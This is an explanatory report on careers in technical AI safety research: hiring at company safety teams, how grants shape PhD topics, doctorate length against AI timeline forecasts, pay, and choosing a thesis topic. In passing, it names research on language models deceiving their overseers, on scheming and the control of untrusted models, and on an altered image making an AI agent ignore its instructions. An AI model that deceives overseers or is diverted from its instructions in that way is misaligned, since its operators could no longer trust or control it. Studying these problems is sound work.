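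*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, an earlier MATS study from May 2024, draws on 31 interviews and compares companies with universities. It uses "iterators" for people who are good at running experiments quickly and learning from the results, and "connectors" for people who develop new ideas by linking experiments to theory. Company safety teams mostly wanted experienced iterators because they had a long backlog of experiments. They also required very strong software skills, since a developer could easily get lost in a frontier lab's enormous codebase.

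Academics also wanted iterators most, but they valued connectors more than the companies did. They particularly liked research that relates transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, to older concepts in AI. Companies mainly study transformers, while academics see them as one of several approaches worth studying. A clever result about one company's model might therefore interest its safety team much more than it would a faculty committee.

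A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected in the comments that managers were the team's most important vacancy and that the study undervalued research engineers. The study's author replied that each manager lets a team hire five to ten more iterators, so teams need fewer managers than iterators. Both comments fit the later finding that a shortage of supervisors limits hiring.

The two studies summarise impressions rather than count answers, and MATS does not say how many of the 23 people worked at frontier labs. John Teichman alone conducted and analysed the 2025 interviews and wrote the report. MATS also has a stake in the result, because it trains candidates, gives them mentors who can act as referees, and uses the report to invite donations. Scarce supervision plausibly explains why employers value references, but MATS did not check this against any organisation's hiring records.

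### Coding agents and junior researchers

Junior researchers have often proved themselves by writing code and running experiments that someone more senior designed. Coding agents can now do a growing share of this work. Some frontier lab teams told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were moving towards using agents that build entire software features by themselves.

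According to the interviews, senior engineers use coding agents much better than juniors, because they notice when an agent's code is badly designed and can tell the agent how to fix it. Juniors more often accept the code as it is, and someone has to rewrite it later. A senior engineer with an agent may therefore have less reason to give a simple task to a junior. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for this kind of technical work within two to five years, and more people who can judge which experiments are worth running and direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations also thought connectors would become more valuable within two years, although few had shown much interest in them in 2024.

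People usually develop this kind of judgement by working under someone experienced, which is hard to arrange when experienced people have no time. One reader of the MATS report asked where juniors could gain experience if the existing organisations had so little capacity. Universities may help, since professors supervise students as part of their job, but a student there may never work on a large shared codebase.

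The forecasts could be wrong. When another reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, its successor's author replied that MATS had not formally checked. His impression was that the types of researcher still made sense but demand was shifting. More recent advertisements show that companies still want people who can get experiments done. In September 2026 OpenAI was looking for "strong executors" for its agent safety team, though it also wanted excellent judgement. Google DeepMind's interviews could help some students, because a weaker programmer who directs an agent well can compete with a stronger one who does not.

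### Do the people who get hired have papers anyway?

A team that doesn't require papers might still hire only people who have several. To find out whether papers matter, we would need the publication records of both successful and unsuccessful applicants.

Anthropic says on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half its technical staff have PhDs and about half had no earlier experience in machine learning. Some people may belong to both groups, such as physicists who moved into AI, so the share who arrived with both a PhD and machine learning experience could be anywhere from almost none to about half. The figures do not separate out the safety teams.

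Anthropic's careers page shows that a PhD is not necessary for a technical job there, but not whether one helps, because it doesn't give the share of applicants who have PhDs. If half of those hired had PhDs and a tenth of applicants did, an applicant with a PhD would be nine times as likely to get a job as one without. If two thirds of applicants had PhDs and half of those hired still did, an applicant with a PhD would be only half as likely.

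Individual careers add little evidence about what safety teams look for. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, wrote an Oxford doctoral thesis on machine learning, causality and interpretability. His CV on the US Congress website (Graham, 2025) shows that he joined in November 2022. He is one person in a leading position, so his background cannot show what a typical member of a safety team had done before joining.

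Many people who reach these teams through fellowships or mentoring probably have papers. Anthropic reports that more than 80% of its earlier fellows produced papers. In the year before February 2025, about ten members of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team supervised around 50 researchers from outside the company, who produced about 25 papers. A student on such a project may come away with both a paper and a reference from someone safety teams trust. If the student then gets a job, an outsider cannot tell whether the paper or the reference led to it.

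Papers could also help earlier in the process. Google DeepMind reads CVs before it interviews anyone, and a published safety paper is an easy way to show both research ability and interest in the subject. But companies accept a wider range of evidence than universities do. Anthropic says in *Join the team* that it values interesting independent research, insightful blog posts and substantial contributions to open-source software, so a good LessWrong post might help with an application there. Anthropic also says that all its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author, so people hired for their engineering skills may still publish.

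### Preparing for both markets

A student who wants to apply for both faculty jobs and company safety teams needs the papers, letters and research plan that a faculty committee expects. They also need to show the safety team that they can work with large models and other people's code, and ideally have a reference from someone in safety who has worked with them.

Some work can help a student get hired by either a company or a university. A student who leads experiments on a large language model with a safety researcher could gain a first-author conference paper, practical experience and a useful reference. But companies and universities reward different roles in a project. Anthropic wants people who prefer fast-moving collaborations to long solo efforts and who pick up tasks outside their job description. A student who spends months fixing a team's experimental code may impress someone who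 later writes them a reference, but still end up in the middle of the author list, where a faculty hiring committee gives little credit.

Gaining the engineering experience also takes time away from papers. Suppose a student is trying to finish a project every seven months to keep up with other faculty candidates. Three months spent learning to work on a large codebase, without producing a paper, would take up almost half the time they have for a project. The student could make up some of that time later if the skills or a coding agent speed up their experiments.

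References may be the hardest thing to get for both markets. If the advisor is a respected safety researcher, the same person can vouch for the student in both places. Otherwise, they have to find time to work with someone else, possibly while the advisor is paying the student to work on a grant.

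## Advisors, research assistantships and who chooses the topic

A student on a research assistantship usually joins a project that the advisor has already described to a funder. How much this limits the student's choice of topic depends on how the advisor worded the proposal, what other money the advisor has, and whether the advisor is willing to supervise something new. Economists have studied how funding affects research topics and careers, but mostly in biomedicine or across all the sciences, and there is little direct evidence about machine learning and almost none about safety.

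### From the grant proposal to the thesis

Research assistantships are the most common way of paying American doctoral students in engineering and computing. *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients* (Kinoshita, Knight and colleagues, 2020) covers 88,949 people who earned doctorates in these fields between 1977 and 2016. Research assistantships were the main source of support for 45% of them, fellowships for 24% and teaching assistantships for 8%. The rest relied on their own money or an employer. The data leave out students on temporary visas, who cannot apply for many American fellowships and so probably depend on assistantships even more.

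Suppose a professor applies for a three-year grant to make image-recognition systems harder to fool. The proposal sets out two aims and budgets for two students' stipends and tuition. If the funder approves it, the professor assigns each student an aim. The students acknowledge the grant in their papers, the professor lists the papers in progress reports, and the students later turn them into thesis chapters. The professor may have thought of the idea behind a student's first chapter a year or two before the student arrived.

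The professor can still change a federally funded project's methods or approach without asking for approval, according to George Washington University's *Change in Scope*. Changing the project's scope or objective requires written approval under the US federal regulations in the eCFR, even if the budget stays the same. *Change in Scope* counts a new direction, aim or purpose as a change of scope.

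In the example, a student could drop one defence and try another. Studying whether language models deceive the people overseeing them would clearly be outside the grant. But the student could perhaps study how an altered image might make an AI agent ignore its instructions, which many people would count as safety research. A broadly worded proposal allows more projects like this.

Research assistants in the US are often nominally expected to work about 20 hours a week. Those hours also count towards the thesis if it is on the same subject as the grant, but otherwise the student has to do the thesis work on top of them.

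A student who wants to leave the subject altogether needs another source of money. The advisor may have a second grant, a gift from a company or, if newly hired, start-up funds from the university. The student could also take a teaching assistantship or move to a new advisor. The new advisor would need to be interested in the topic and have money to fund it, and might expect the student to work on one of their own grants. In every case, the student has to finish or abandon their current papers.

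### What a safety project costs the advisor

Professors have their own reasons to keep students on the grant's project. The National Academies describe them as facing intense pressure to win grants, publish in prominent venues and build a team whose successes add to their own reputation. In the example, the two students have six years of work between them over the life of the grant, so if one spends a year on an unrelated safety problem, the project loses a sixth of its student time. Paying for that year with other money would comply with the grant's spending rules but would not produce the missing results, which the professor will need when applying for the next grant.

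Even an advisor who thinks safety is important may hesitate to support a student's safety project, because the advisor has to learn enough about an unfamiliar subject to tell good ideas from bad ones, and other students may lose a colleague who maintained the group's code. These problems matter most to a new professor with one or two students and a tenure review ahead, while a professor with ten students and several grants might hardly notice them. Some advisors may even welcome the project, since safety has become a popular subject and could attract new applicants and funders.

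The AAU, an association of American research universities, says the advantage of an assistantship is that it ensures the advisor's focused interest in the student's research. However, Kaushik (2022) argues in *Improving Graduate-Student Mentorship by Investing in Traineeship Grants* that tying mentorship to advisors' grants often leads to unreasonable demands and poor relationships.

Disagreements about the topic are difficult partly because the student is at once the advisor's employee, collaborator and apprentice, as Artiles Fonseca (2019) points out in *Choice in the Advisor Selection Processes of Doctoral Engineering Programs*. She notes that a poor relationship with the advisor is one of the main reasons students leave without a doctorate.

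### Do students with their own funding choose more freely?

If grants restrict topics, students who bring their own money should have more choice of topic. The best evidence comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) Graduate Research Fellowship Program, which supports about 2,000 new students a year and gives unfunded honourable mentions to other strong applicants.

Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program*, compared fellows with honourable mentions whose applications were in the same quality group. They used each person's background to estimate the chance of winning, then gave more weight to people whose result was unlikely. For example, if two people each had an 80% chance of winning, the one who received an honourable mention would get a weight of 5 (1 ÷ 0.2) and the one who won a fellowship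 would get 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8). This makes the two groups more alike on everything the researchers measured. Tom Hoffer, one of the evaluators, reports that the survey covered 7,014 fellows and 3,199 honourable mentions from 1994 to 2011, though the main comparison used only one quality group.

| Outcome | Fellows' difference, in standard deviations | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to choose research projects | +0.10 | Yes |
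| Ease of changing advisor | +0.02 | No |
| Ease of changing department | −0.05 | No |
| Changing field of study | −0.06 | No |
| Opportunities to do research through training | −0.10 | Yes |
| Finishing a PhD within ten years | +0.44 | Yes |

A difference of 0.10 is small, and means that the average fellow reported more choice of projects than 54% of honourable mentions. In one of the evaluators' additional models, fellows did think it slightly easier to change advisor, so the result in the table is not certain.

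The comparison may understate how much freedom a fellowship gives, because some students with honourable mentions may have had other fellowships, and some fellows may have won theirs after joining a project they did not want to leave. The survey also relied on people's impressions and did not check what they worked on. Even so, fellows needed a professor to supervise them, and the money did not make them much more likely to feel they could leave that professor.

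Fellows also reported slightly less research training, which may be a drawback of their independence. *Training the scientific workforce* (Blume-Kohout and Adhikari, 2016) found a related difference in careers. A taskforce at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, had recommended supporting fewer students on assistantships and more on fellowships and traineeships. The paper tested the possible effects of this change using survey data from biomedical departments and their new PhDs.

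Blume-Kohout and Adhikari found that people who had mainly been research assistants were more likely to take research-focused jobs than those who had been fellows or trainees. Stronger students may be more likely to win fellowships, so a simple comparison would confuse the effects of ability and funding. The researchers therefore used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that changes how students are funded but should not otherwise affect their careers.

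Kinoshita and colleagues estimate that research assistants are 4.6 to 11 percentage points more likely than comparable fellows to take research jobs. They suggest that professors train and manage assistants more closely because the assistants' work contributes directly to the professors' own. A student who uses a fellowship to work on safety under an uninterested advisor might therefore be free to choose a problem but get little help solving it.

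### The price of changing direction

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much funding it takes to persuade established scientists to change research direction. Most NIH applicants propose their own topics, but the agency also runs targeted competitions, each offering roughly $2–3 million for research on a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. Myers had data on who applied and what they published before and after applying.

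*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) first compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. It found that the winners published more than the losers and that their work moved closer to the subject of the competition. Both effects faded after four to five years.

To estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction, he measured how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the subject of a competition and looked at who chose to enter. A scientist who studies brain tumours can apply for a brain tumour grant with little extra effort, but one who studies the heart would have to learn a new field. The fewer scientists a slightly larger prize attracted from distant fields, the more money it must take to make them switch.

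Myers estimated that scientists would need to expect about $4 million in research funding to change their work by 30%, measured by how much the new project differed from their earlier ones. That is more than any common type of NIH grant provides. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation would take four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies a starting budget of about $330,000 a year. Myers also knew of no grant intended simply to help a laboratory change its focus, because funders expect their money to produce research.

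These amounts are probably a poor guide for machine learning students. Myers studied people who run biomedical laboratories, who may need new equipment, samples and staff to move from one disease to another. A machine learning student can use the same computers and much of the same software for a paper on image recognition and a paper on deception. Projects often take a year or less, so a student may have four or five chances to change subjects between papers during an American doctorate.

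The student would still have to learn a new literature, and the advisor would still have to do the work the grant funds. Experiments on the largest models also need computing time or special access, which a grant for another project may not cover.

The results on careers may not carry over well either. Donna Ginther, an economist who studies scientific careers, points out that each field is a different labour market, and that engineering has shorter postdocs and much higher salaries than biomedicine. Companies hire so many machine learning graduates that a former fellow may have less trouble finding a research job than a biologist would.

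### Finding someone to supervise safety

There does not seem to be a reliable count of professors who would supervise a thesis on safety. A student interested in interpretability or red-teaming can probably find an advisor at many large departments, since Silva found many safety papers on those topics. But Silva found fewer than five papers a year on problems such as scheming and the control of untrusted systems, and company researchers may have written some of those. Few professors can therefore have published much on these problems at the conferences Silva covered, although some may have posted work elsewhere.

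Each professor can also take only a few students. At the median rate in the Taulbee Survey, 100 professors willing to supervise safety research would graduate about 45 students a year in total, some of whom would be working on other subjects.

If the advisor knows little about safety, the student can look for a second advisor in the same department, at another university or at a safety organisation. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, for example, has supervised dozens of people from outside the company. An outside mentor can suggest a problem, notice when an idea has already failed and later write a reference. But outside mentors usually cannot pay the student's stipend or approve the thesis, so the main advisor still has to agree to the project.

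The main advisor also has to share the credit. CSRankings splits credit for a paper equally among its authors, so adding two outside mentors to a paper by a student and a professor would reduce the professor's share from a half to a quarter. The professor may still be better off if the mentors make the paper possible. Co-advising is easiest when the project fits the professor's grant, or when the student can do most of the work during a summer that would otherwise go to an internship.

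### When the grant is for safety

A safety grant lets a professor pay a student to work on safety, but the professor has promised the funder a particular project. Suppose a professor wins three years of funding to study the internal workings of small language models. After a year, the student decides that interpretability is moving too slowly and wants to study how people could safely use a model they do not trust. The grant doesn't cover that work. A private funder might agree to the change more quickly than a federal agency, but the professor would still have to explain why the original plan no longer seemed worthwhile, and might be reluctant to if they hoped for another grant.

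The funder's definition of safety can also limit what a student can study. A student who found something surprising about how models store facts might not be able to pursue it on a grant that used the Future of Life Institute's strict definition. The student could pursue it on an ordinary interpretability grant, but might have to justify time spent on catastrophic risk.

If machine learning professors behave like the scientists Myers studied, safety grants will mostly attract those whose work is already close to the topic. A grant open to robustness research, for example, might go to a group that would have studied robustness anyway, and its students' topics might barely change. The grant could still be worth the money, because Myers found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, possibly productive enough to outweigh the extra cost.

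If funding changed a professor's research direction for only four to five years, a funder who wanted a permanent change might be disappointed, but the effect would still last for most of a student's doctorate.

### Cuts to federal funding

*Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem*, which covers nearly all graduates since 1950, finds that the federal government is by far the largest supporter of doctoral training in science and engineering in the United States. It also suggests that each additional student the government funds leads to roughly one more PhD graduate. If cuts have the opposite effect, funding 100 fewer students would eventually mean about 100 fewer graduates.

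Computing depends heavily on the NSF. *Federal Funding of Doctoral Recipients*, by Chang, Cheng and colleagues, shows that the NSF supports more graduate students per dollar than other federal agencies. The NSF says it funded more than 6,900 dissertations in AI and quantum science between 2000 and 2022, or about 300 a year.

This support has become less certain. Undark's *The Uncertain and Shifting Future of Ph.D.s in Science* (2025) reports that some universities reduced or paused PhD admissions for the following academic year because of cuts to federal science funding. The Brennan Center's *The Cost of the Trump Administration's Attacks on Research Funding* (2026) reports that NSF grantmaking then slowed drastically after the new fiscal year began. In late April 2026, the Trump administration removed every member of the board that oversees the NSF.

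It is unclear how many machine learning students these changes have affected. An advisor who has lost a grant will probably have less money for students whose topics do not fit the advisor's remaining grants. Students may also find it harder to change advisors if the professor they want to join is waiting for a funding decision.

Private safety funders could become more important as a result. Some professors who previously ignored them might apply, which would give students more potential supervisors in safety. But those students would depend on a few funders' views about which problems matter.

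### How much a good advisor can help

Researchers outside universities also have to satisfy someone else, since companies want research they can use and independent researchers need to show their funders progress. A doctorate can offer more freedom than either kind of work. Some machine learning advisors let students work on almost anything, and departments rarely dismiss a student just because one project fails. Students have several years before they have to persuade examiners that their work was worthwhile.

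On this view, students should choose a topic and then find an advisor who will support it, even if for different reasons. A professor who wants to publish on a popular subject could be as useful to a safety-minded student as one who worries about catastrophe. The small effect of the NSF fellowship is consistent with this view. Between two groups of equal size, a difference of 0.10 standard deviations would account for only about a quarter of 1% of the variation in how much choice students reported. Advisors may explain much more of it, but Bartolone and colleagues did not estimate their effect on choice.

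Finding the right advisor can be difficult, though. Some departments admit students before they have an advisor. This gives students time to get to know professors, but Physics Today's *The intricacies of graduate adviser selection* warns that it can delay the degree and that competition for places may push students into unsuitable groups. Applicants who approach a particular advisor, as is common in Britain, avoid that search but may know little about how the advisor treats students who change their minds.

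Applicants can ask which grants pay the current students, when those grants end, and whether anyone in the group has led a project that was their own idea. Former students may be more candid than current ones about what happened when someone wanted to change research topics.

Choosing an advisor carefully at the start does not help a student who becomes interested in safety only in the third year. By then they may have two papers, a half-finished third and an advisor whose grant has another year to run. They might find it easier to wait for the grant to end while looking for a co-advisor and applying for other funding, but that year could be a third of the time left in the degree.

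## The length of a doctorate set against forecasts of AI progress

A student who waits a year for a grant to run out gives up more if AI might transform the whole field before they graduate. Many safety-minded students think about this in terms of AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability. They usually mean transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A doctorate takes three to seven years, which is ordinary training for someone who expects transformative AI in thirty years, but someone who expects it in four could still be writing their thesis when it arrives and have no time left to use what they learned.

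In a May interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said that Anthropic's Jack Clark sees a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. Todd's advice covers three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau in AI progress.

A much longer forecast also made one master's student in Amsterdam hesitate over a planned PhD in AI safety. The student, who posted *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, began to consider engineering after putting the chance of human-level AI within 15 years at about 50%.

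Nearly all the evidence on whether to do a doctorate comes from forum posts, interviews and personal websites, mostly with or by people who found research jobs. Nobody seems to have followed a group of applicants to compare those who did a doctorate with those who didn't.

### Training people to lead research

In a blog post, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI argues that more people entering AI safety should do a PhD. He thinks the field has too few research leads, the people who come up with research directions, choose between them and decide what to do when results come in. Bilal Chughtai (2024) recommends the post to applicants in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*.

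Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often see right away that it will fail. A student who brings a new idea to the advisor every week gets far more practice at judging ideas than one who waits for each experiment to finish. The student can also learn from other professors, postdocs and older students. After a year or two of working mostly on other people's ideas, the student can move on to their own and still have time for two or more ambitious projects.

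Gleave thinks the alternatives to a doctorate usually teach this less well. Independent researchers can work on whatever they like but often have no mentor. Engineers at companies learn to build things faster than students do, but they mostly carry out someone else's plan. He does not think most people in safety need a doctorate, and he would probably choose an engineering job at a top safety non-profit over a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety. He also estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years, which makes that path unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI sooner.

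Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and has only an undergraduate degree, joked to 80,000 Hours that the most important thing in his career was "not wasting five years of my life in a PhD". But he also said that doctorates are often better than company jobs for learning to set a research agenda, because supervisors tend to let students do what they want.

Many research leads have PhDs, but that is weak evidence that the PhD made them research leads. Departments admit people who already look promising, and Gleave accepts that this selection may explain some of their later success. He also warns that a doctorate teaches students to predict whether a project will work but does little to teach them to judge whether the result would matter for safety.

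### Lock-in, mentors and credentials

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* makes the opposite case, drawing on a former student's experience of starting and quitting a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany. The former student objects that a doctorate keeps people for years in a place where they hear little about the problems companies face. In this account, many academics respond to an idea by asking whether it would make a publishable paper, and most papers then have no practical effect, whereas someone inside a company can put a solution into use directly.

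The former student also disputes that doctorates teach well, arguing that projects last months or years, students often work alone, and the supervisor may meet them only once a week and know little about their subject. Gleave describes weekly feedback and the former student describes isolation, but both accounts could be accurate for different research groups. Both writers think the quality of the mentor matters enormously. Nanda adds that the most famous supervisors are often the worst because they are too busy, and that managers at companies vary just as much.

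The former student points out that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. Companies often accept experience instead of a PhD. Chughtai replies that government agencies and other large organisations care more about degrees, partly because they find it harder to judge technical ability themselves. Anyone who wants to become a professor and start a safety group will need a doctorate.

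Limited computing power is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. The former student called it a "medium-sized deal" in a reply to a reader. Academics can show that an idea works on a model with about seven billion parameters, but someone with a larger budget then has to like it enough to try it on a bigger one. University groups can often afford to run a frontier model or train it slightly further.

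### An illustrative comparison

This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of timelines. Suppose someone who takes a research job now contributes one unit of useful safety research a year. If they do a five-year doctorate first, they contribute half a unit a year as a student and 1.5 units a year afterwards. Also assume that research stops being useful when transformative AI arrives, in either four or fifteen years. The table also shows what happens if the doctorate is better or worse than this.

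| Assumption about the doctorate | AI in 4 years: job now | AI in 4 years: doctorate | AI in 15 years: job now | AI in 15 years: doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a unit a year during, 1.5 after | 4 | 2 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Nothing useful during, 1.5 after | 4 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Half a unit a year during, 1 after | 4 | 2 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Half a unit a year during, 2 after | 4 | 2 | 15 | 22.5 |

Assume that a doctorate takes five years and that an employee produces one unit of useful research a year. If transformative AI arrives in four years, the student never gets to use the training after graduating, so the doctorate can match the job only if students do as much useful research as employees. If it arrives in fifteen years, the comparison depends mainly on how much the doctorate improves later work. A student who produces half a unit a year during the degree has to produce more than 1.25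 units a year afterwards to come out ahead.

Few people are certain which timeline is right. Under the assumptions in the first row, the doctorate gains 2.5 units if the timeline is long and loses 2 if it is short, so it is the better choice if the probability of the short timeline is below 56%. That threshold rises to 79% if the doctorate doubles later output. If the doctorate raises later output by only a fifth, it is not the better choice at any probability.

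Over a wide range of forecasts, whether a doctorate is worth the time depends on how much it improves a person's research, which nobody has measured. Jobs also train people, so a doctorate should be compared with what the same person would have learned at work. Some people find a threefold improvement plausible because a few researchers produce much more valuable work than the rest.

The example also assumes a unit of research is equally useful whenever it is done. Early research may be worth more because others can build on it, and some problems take many steps that must be done in order. If each year's research is worth 10% less than the previous year's, the doctorate in the first row falls slightly behind even under the long timeline, with 7.8 units against 7.9.

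### Does being able to leave remove the cost?

Chughtai advises junior safety researchers to apply for PhDs if they have no firm plans, even if they are unsure about doing one. An application costs about $80, and the whole process takes a few days to a few weeks of full-time work. Because applicants wait most of a year before starting, they can decide later whether to accept. They can also leave during the degree if a better opportunity comes up.

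Chughtai followed this advice himself. He applied after a safety research programme and about a year of technical work, received several good offers, and became keener on doing a PhD over the following year. FAR.AI's profile page, *Bilal Chughtai*, now lists him at Google DeepMind, though he may have started a doctorate first.

Nanda calls the belief that people need to finish a PhD "completely false" and says that if a student has a job offer from a serious research organisation, the doctorate may already have served its purpose. He adds that students can often take a year's leave of absence quite easily.

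Suppose the student in the example learns after two years which timeline is right. Under the short timeline, they leave for a job and contribute one unit as a student and two at work, for a total of three. Being able to leave halves the loss and makes the doctorate in the first row the better choice whenever the chance of the short timeline is below 71%, up from 56%.

But people with jobs can switch too. If the employee learns after two years that the long timeline is right and starts a doctorate, they contribute 16.5 units, only one fewer than someone who started immediately. Once both people can switch, the threshold falls to 50%. The option to leave a PhD is therefore worth less than it first appears, although returning to university would mean a large pay cut and another round of applications.

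Students also have to recognize when to leave. The former student in Germany planned, before starting, to review the choice later, and then found that they were unhappy, unproductive and no longer convinced that the work mattered. They say that planning the review early made it easier to leave, and that many others stay because quitting feels like failure. International students may have less choice, since their right to live in the country can depend on being enrolled. A leave of absence can also become permanent. In *I dropped out of my PhD*, samzliu describes taking leave to work on a start-up, able in theory to return but with no plan to do so.

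### The advisor and later students

Chughtai warns that quitting a PhD may upset the advisor and have bad effects on the wider safety community, though he thinks that people who readily take up new opportunities leave in every field.

Advisors spend the most time on a student in the first two years. A student who leaves in the third year does so just as that effort begins to produce results, perhaps with a grant half finished. Each professor supervises few students to completion and will notice when one leaves. If two in a row left for frontier labs, the professor might reasonably ask the next safety-minded applicant how long they planned to stay, or choose someone else.

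There is no evidence on how often this happens. Some advisors may see a job at a well-known company as a success for the group, and a former student there can bring new collaborations. Chughtai recommends an honest conversation before accepting the place. This would help because the professor could then avoid giving that student the part of a grant that most needs several years of work. But an applicant who admits they might leave early risks losing the offer, so those most likely to leave have the most reason not to mention it.

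The former student in Germany says that safety-minded people may add a researcher to the field when they take PhD places that would otherwise go to people uninterested in safety. A safety organisation, by contrast, would have hired another safety researcher in their place. Much of the gain from the PhD place disappears if the student leaves after two years for a job that another safety researcher would have taken.

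### Personal fit

Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, thought people were giving forecasts too much weight. Lawsen argues in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023) that a person's fit with a particular doctorate can easily matter more. Supervisors differ in how much they direct and support students, research groups differ in how closely people work together, and only some careers require the degree.

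He tested this with estimates from Metaculus, a forecasting website, where the median date for AGI was then July 2027. Forecasters gave a 41% chance that AGI was more than six years away and a 9% chance that it already existed. Excluding the possibility that AGI already existed, the chance that a six-year delay would end before AGI arrived was 41 ÷ 91, or 45%. A delay would therefore be worthwhile if it made someone's later work a little more than twice as valuable.

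This calculation understates the downside of waiting, because it treats a career that begins a month before AGI the same as one that begins thirty years before. But it also assumes that students produce nothing for six years, and Lawsen points out that a PhD is more like a junior research job. He accepts that very short timelines weaken the case for a doctorate that only builds skills.

One reader objected that even if fit matters more, shorter timelines should still lead fewer people to do PhDs. The illustrative example supports both claims. Suppose two people each think there is a 60% chance of AI in four years. One would double their later output by doing a doctorate and should do it, while the other would raise theirs by half and should take the job. If both come to think the chance is 80%, both should take the job.

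Todd argues that not everyone has to plan around the shortest AI timeline, because a new graduate has much less influence now than a senior official. A graduate who could do little in the next three years loses less by spending them on training.

### What a student gives up in pay

OpenAI advertises a salary of $295,000 to $500,000, plus equity, for its *Researcher, Alignment* role. Transformer estimates that a stipend is about a fifth of technical pay there, which would be $59,000 at the bottom of that range, though many American stipends are lower.

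A student on $59,000 would earn $236,000 a year less than the bottom of the range. Over the median American doctorate of 5.6 years, that comes to about $1.3 million before tax, without counting equity or pay rises.

Few people face this choice when they start a doctorate, because they would not yet qualify for the role. A new graduate is more likely to compare the stipend with a fellowship, a junior engineering job or a short grant for independent research. Gleave notes that going from undergraduate life to a PhD stipend can feel like getting richer, while leaving a company job for one means a severe pay cut.

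Staying in a PhD costs more as the student becomes more employable. A fourth-year student with two years left and an offer at the bottom of OpenAI's range would give up about $470,000 by staying. The pressure to leave is therefore strongest on the students whom advisors most want to keep and safety companies most want to hire.

Students usually get more freedom to choose and publish their work in return for lower pay. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff examined papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided some projects because they might not get permission to publish them. A student worried about such restrictions might accept a lower income even if they expect advanced AI soon.

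### Milestones and summers

Even a student who plans to stay for the full degree has reasons to choose projects that finish within a year. American students typically have to propose a thesis a year or two after the qualifying exam, and the proposal usually describes both finished and planned papers. A student with two papers can present them as the first chapters, while one who has spent the time on a single unfinished problem has to persuade the committee that the research will succeed. British students have to show progress even sooner, because their first review comes after about a year.

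Internship recruiting also favours short projects. Companies often recruit in the autumn and winter for the following summer. A paper submitted to NeurIPS in May normally gets a decision in September, in time to be listed on those applications. A student whose project will take another eighteen months has less to list.

An American student might spend half of the first two years on courses, three later summers at companies, and the last six months writing the thesis and looking for work. That leaves about 40 of the 67 months in a median doctorate for research. Once the internships begin, the longest uninterrupted stretch is about nine months. The student could return to a longer project each autumn, but other groups may have published on the problem in the meantime, and the models may have changed.

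Publishing quickly is easier in machine learning than in most sciences. Transformer contrasts it with biology and astrophysics, where a publishable result can take an entire six-year PhD. Many safety experiments on existing models can be done between September and May, but some problems need years of groundwork.

The same timetable makes it easier to leave the doctorate early. A student who finishes a paper every year can leave after any of them with work to show an employer, and many American departments award a master's degree along the way. An internship with a safety team also lets a student try the job before giving up the doctorate.

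### Students who left and students who stayed

The clearest recent case of someone leaving a PhD for a safety job is Josh Engels, who was studying interpretability. Neel Nanda told Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that he had persuaded Engels to drop out a few years early and join his team, and admitted to being "very biased" about whether this was right. According to his MATS mentor profile, Engels had been in Max Tegmark's research group and now works on post-training models and stress-testing alignment at Google DeepMind. Leaving early has not kept him from mentoring junior researchers. He looks for applicants who have led at least one research project, experience that a doctorate is one way to get.

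According to his website, Zhengxuan Wu completed a computer science PhD at Stanford in 2026 and now studies interpretability at Google DeepMind. Engels reached the same company from the same field without a doctorate. Both routes are possible, but these two cases don't show how either researcher would have done on the other route.

Finishing a PhD does not guarantee a safety job. In February, three months before she expected to graduate, Liu (2026) wrote in *job diary* that finding work in language models and alignment as a PhD student was "super challenging". She had learned from fine-tuning models how much safety research depends on engineering, such as speeding up experiments and working out why they crash.

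Irpan (2021) describes choosing a one-year residency at Google Research over a PhD and then staying to work on robotics. Five years later, about the length of a computer science doctorate, he had no regrets and thought the choice had been right given what he knew about himself. But he joined before the recent rush into AI, and his job was not in safety.

These accounts leave out most of the people who would help settle the question, such as students who left for a safety job that ended badly or who wanted to leave but never got an offer. The Taulbee Survey records where new PhDs go, so it misses students who quit before finishing. Departments could ask students who quit whether they are leaving for a safety job, which would at least show how common cases like Engels's are.

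## Choosing a topic that serves both safety and an ordinary career

Students usually have to choose a topic before they know whether anyone will hire them to work on safety. In *How to choose a PhD with AI safety in mind*, someone about to start a PhD on crowd simulation asks whether a roughly related topic would make it harder to move into safety later. In *Choosing a future proof undergraduate AI safety thesis*, a student asks which research directions will stay "valued and in demand".

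One option is a career hedge, a topic that is useful whether or not a safety career works out. This is usually a safety-adjacent topic, one that helps a career in mainstream machine learning and may also be relevant to safety. Nobody seems to have tracked what happened to students who hedged. The evidence comes from tests of safety benchmarks, a few papers about the field's history and problems, and advice from individual researchers.

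### When the middle option wins

The scores in this table are invented for illustration. They run from 0 to 10 and combine how well the student's career goes with how much the work helps safety.

| Thesis topic | A safety job appears | Only mainstream jobs appear |
|---|---|---|
| Core safety, such as controlling untrusted models | 10 | 2 |
| Safety-adjacent, such as interpretability | 7 | 6 |
| Unrelated, such as faster image generation | 3 | 8 |

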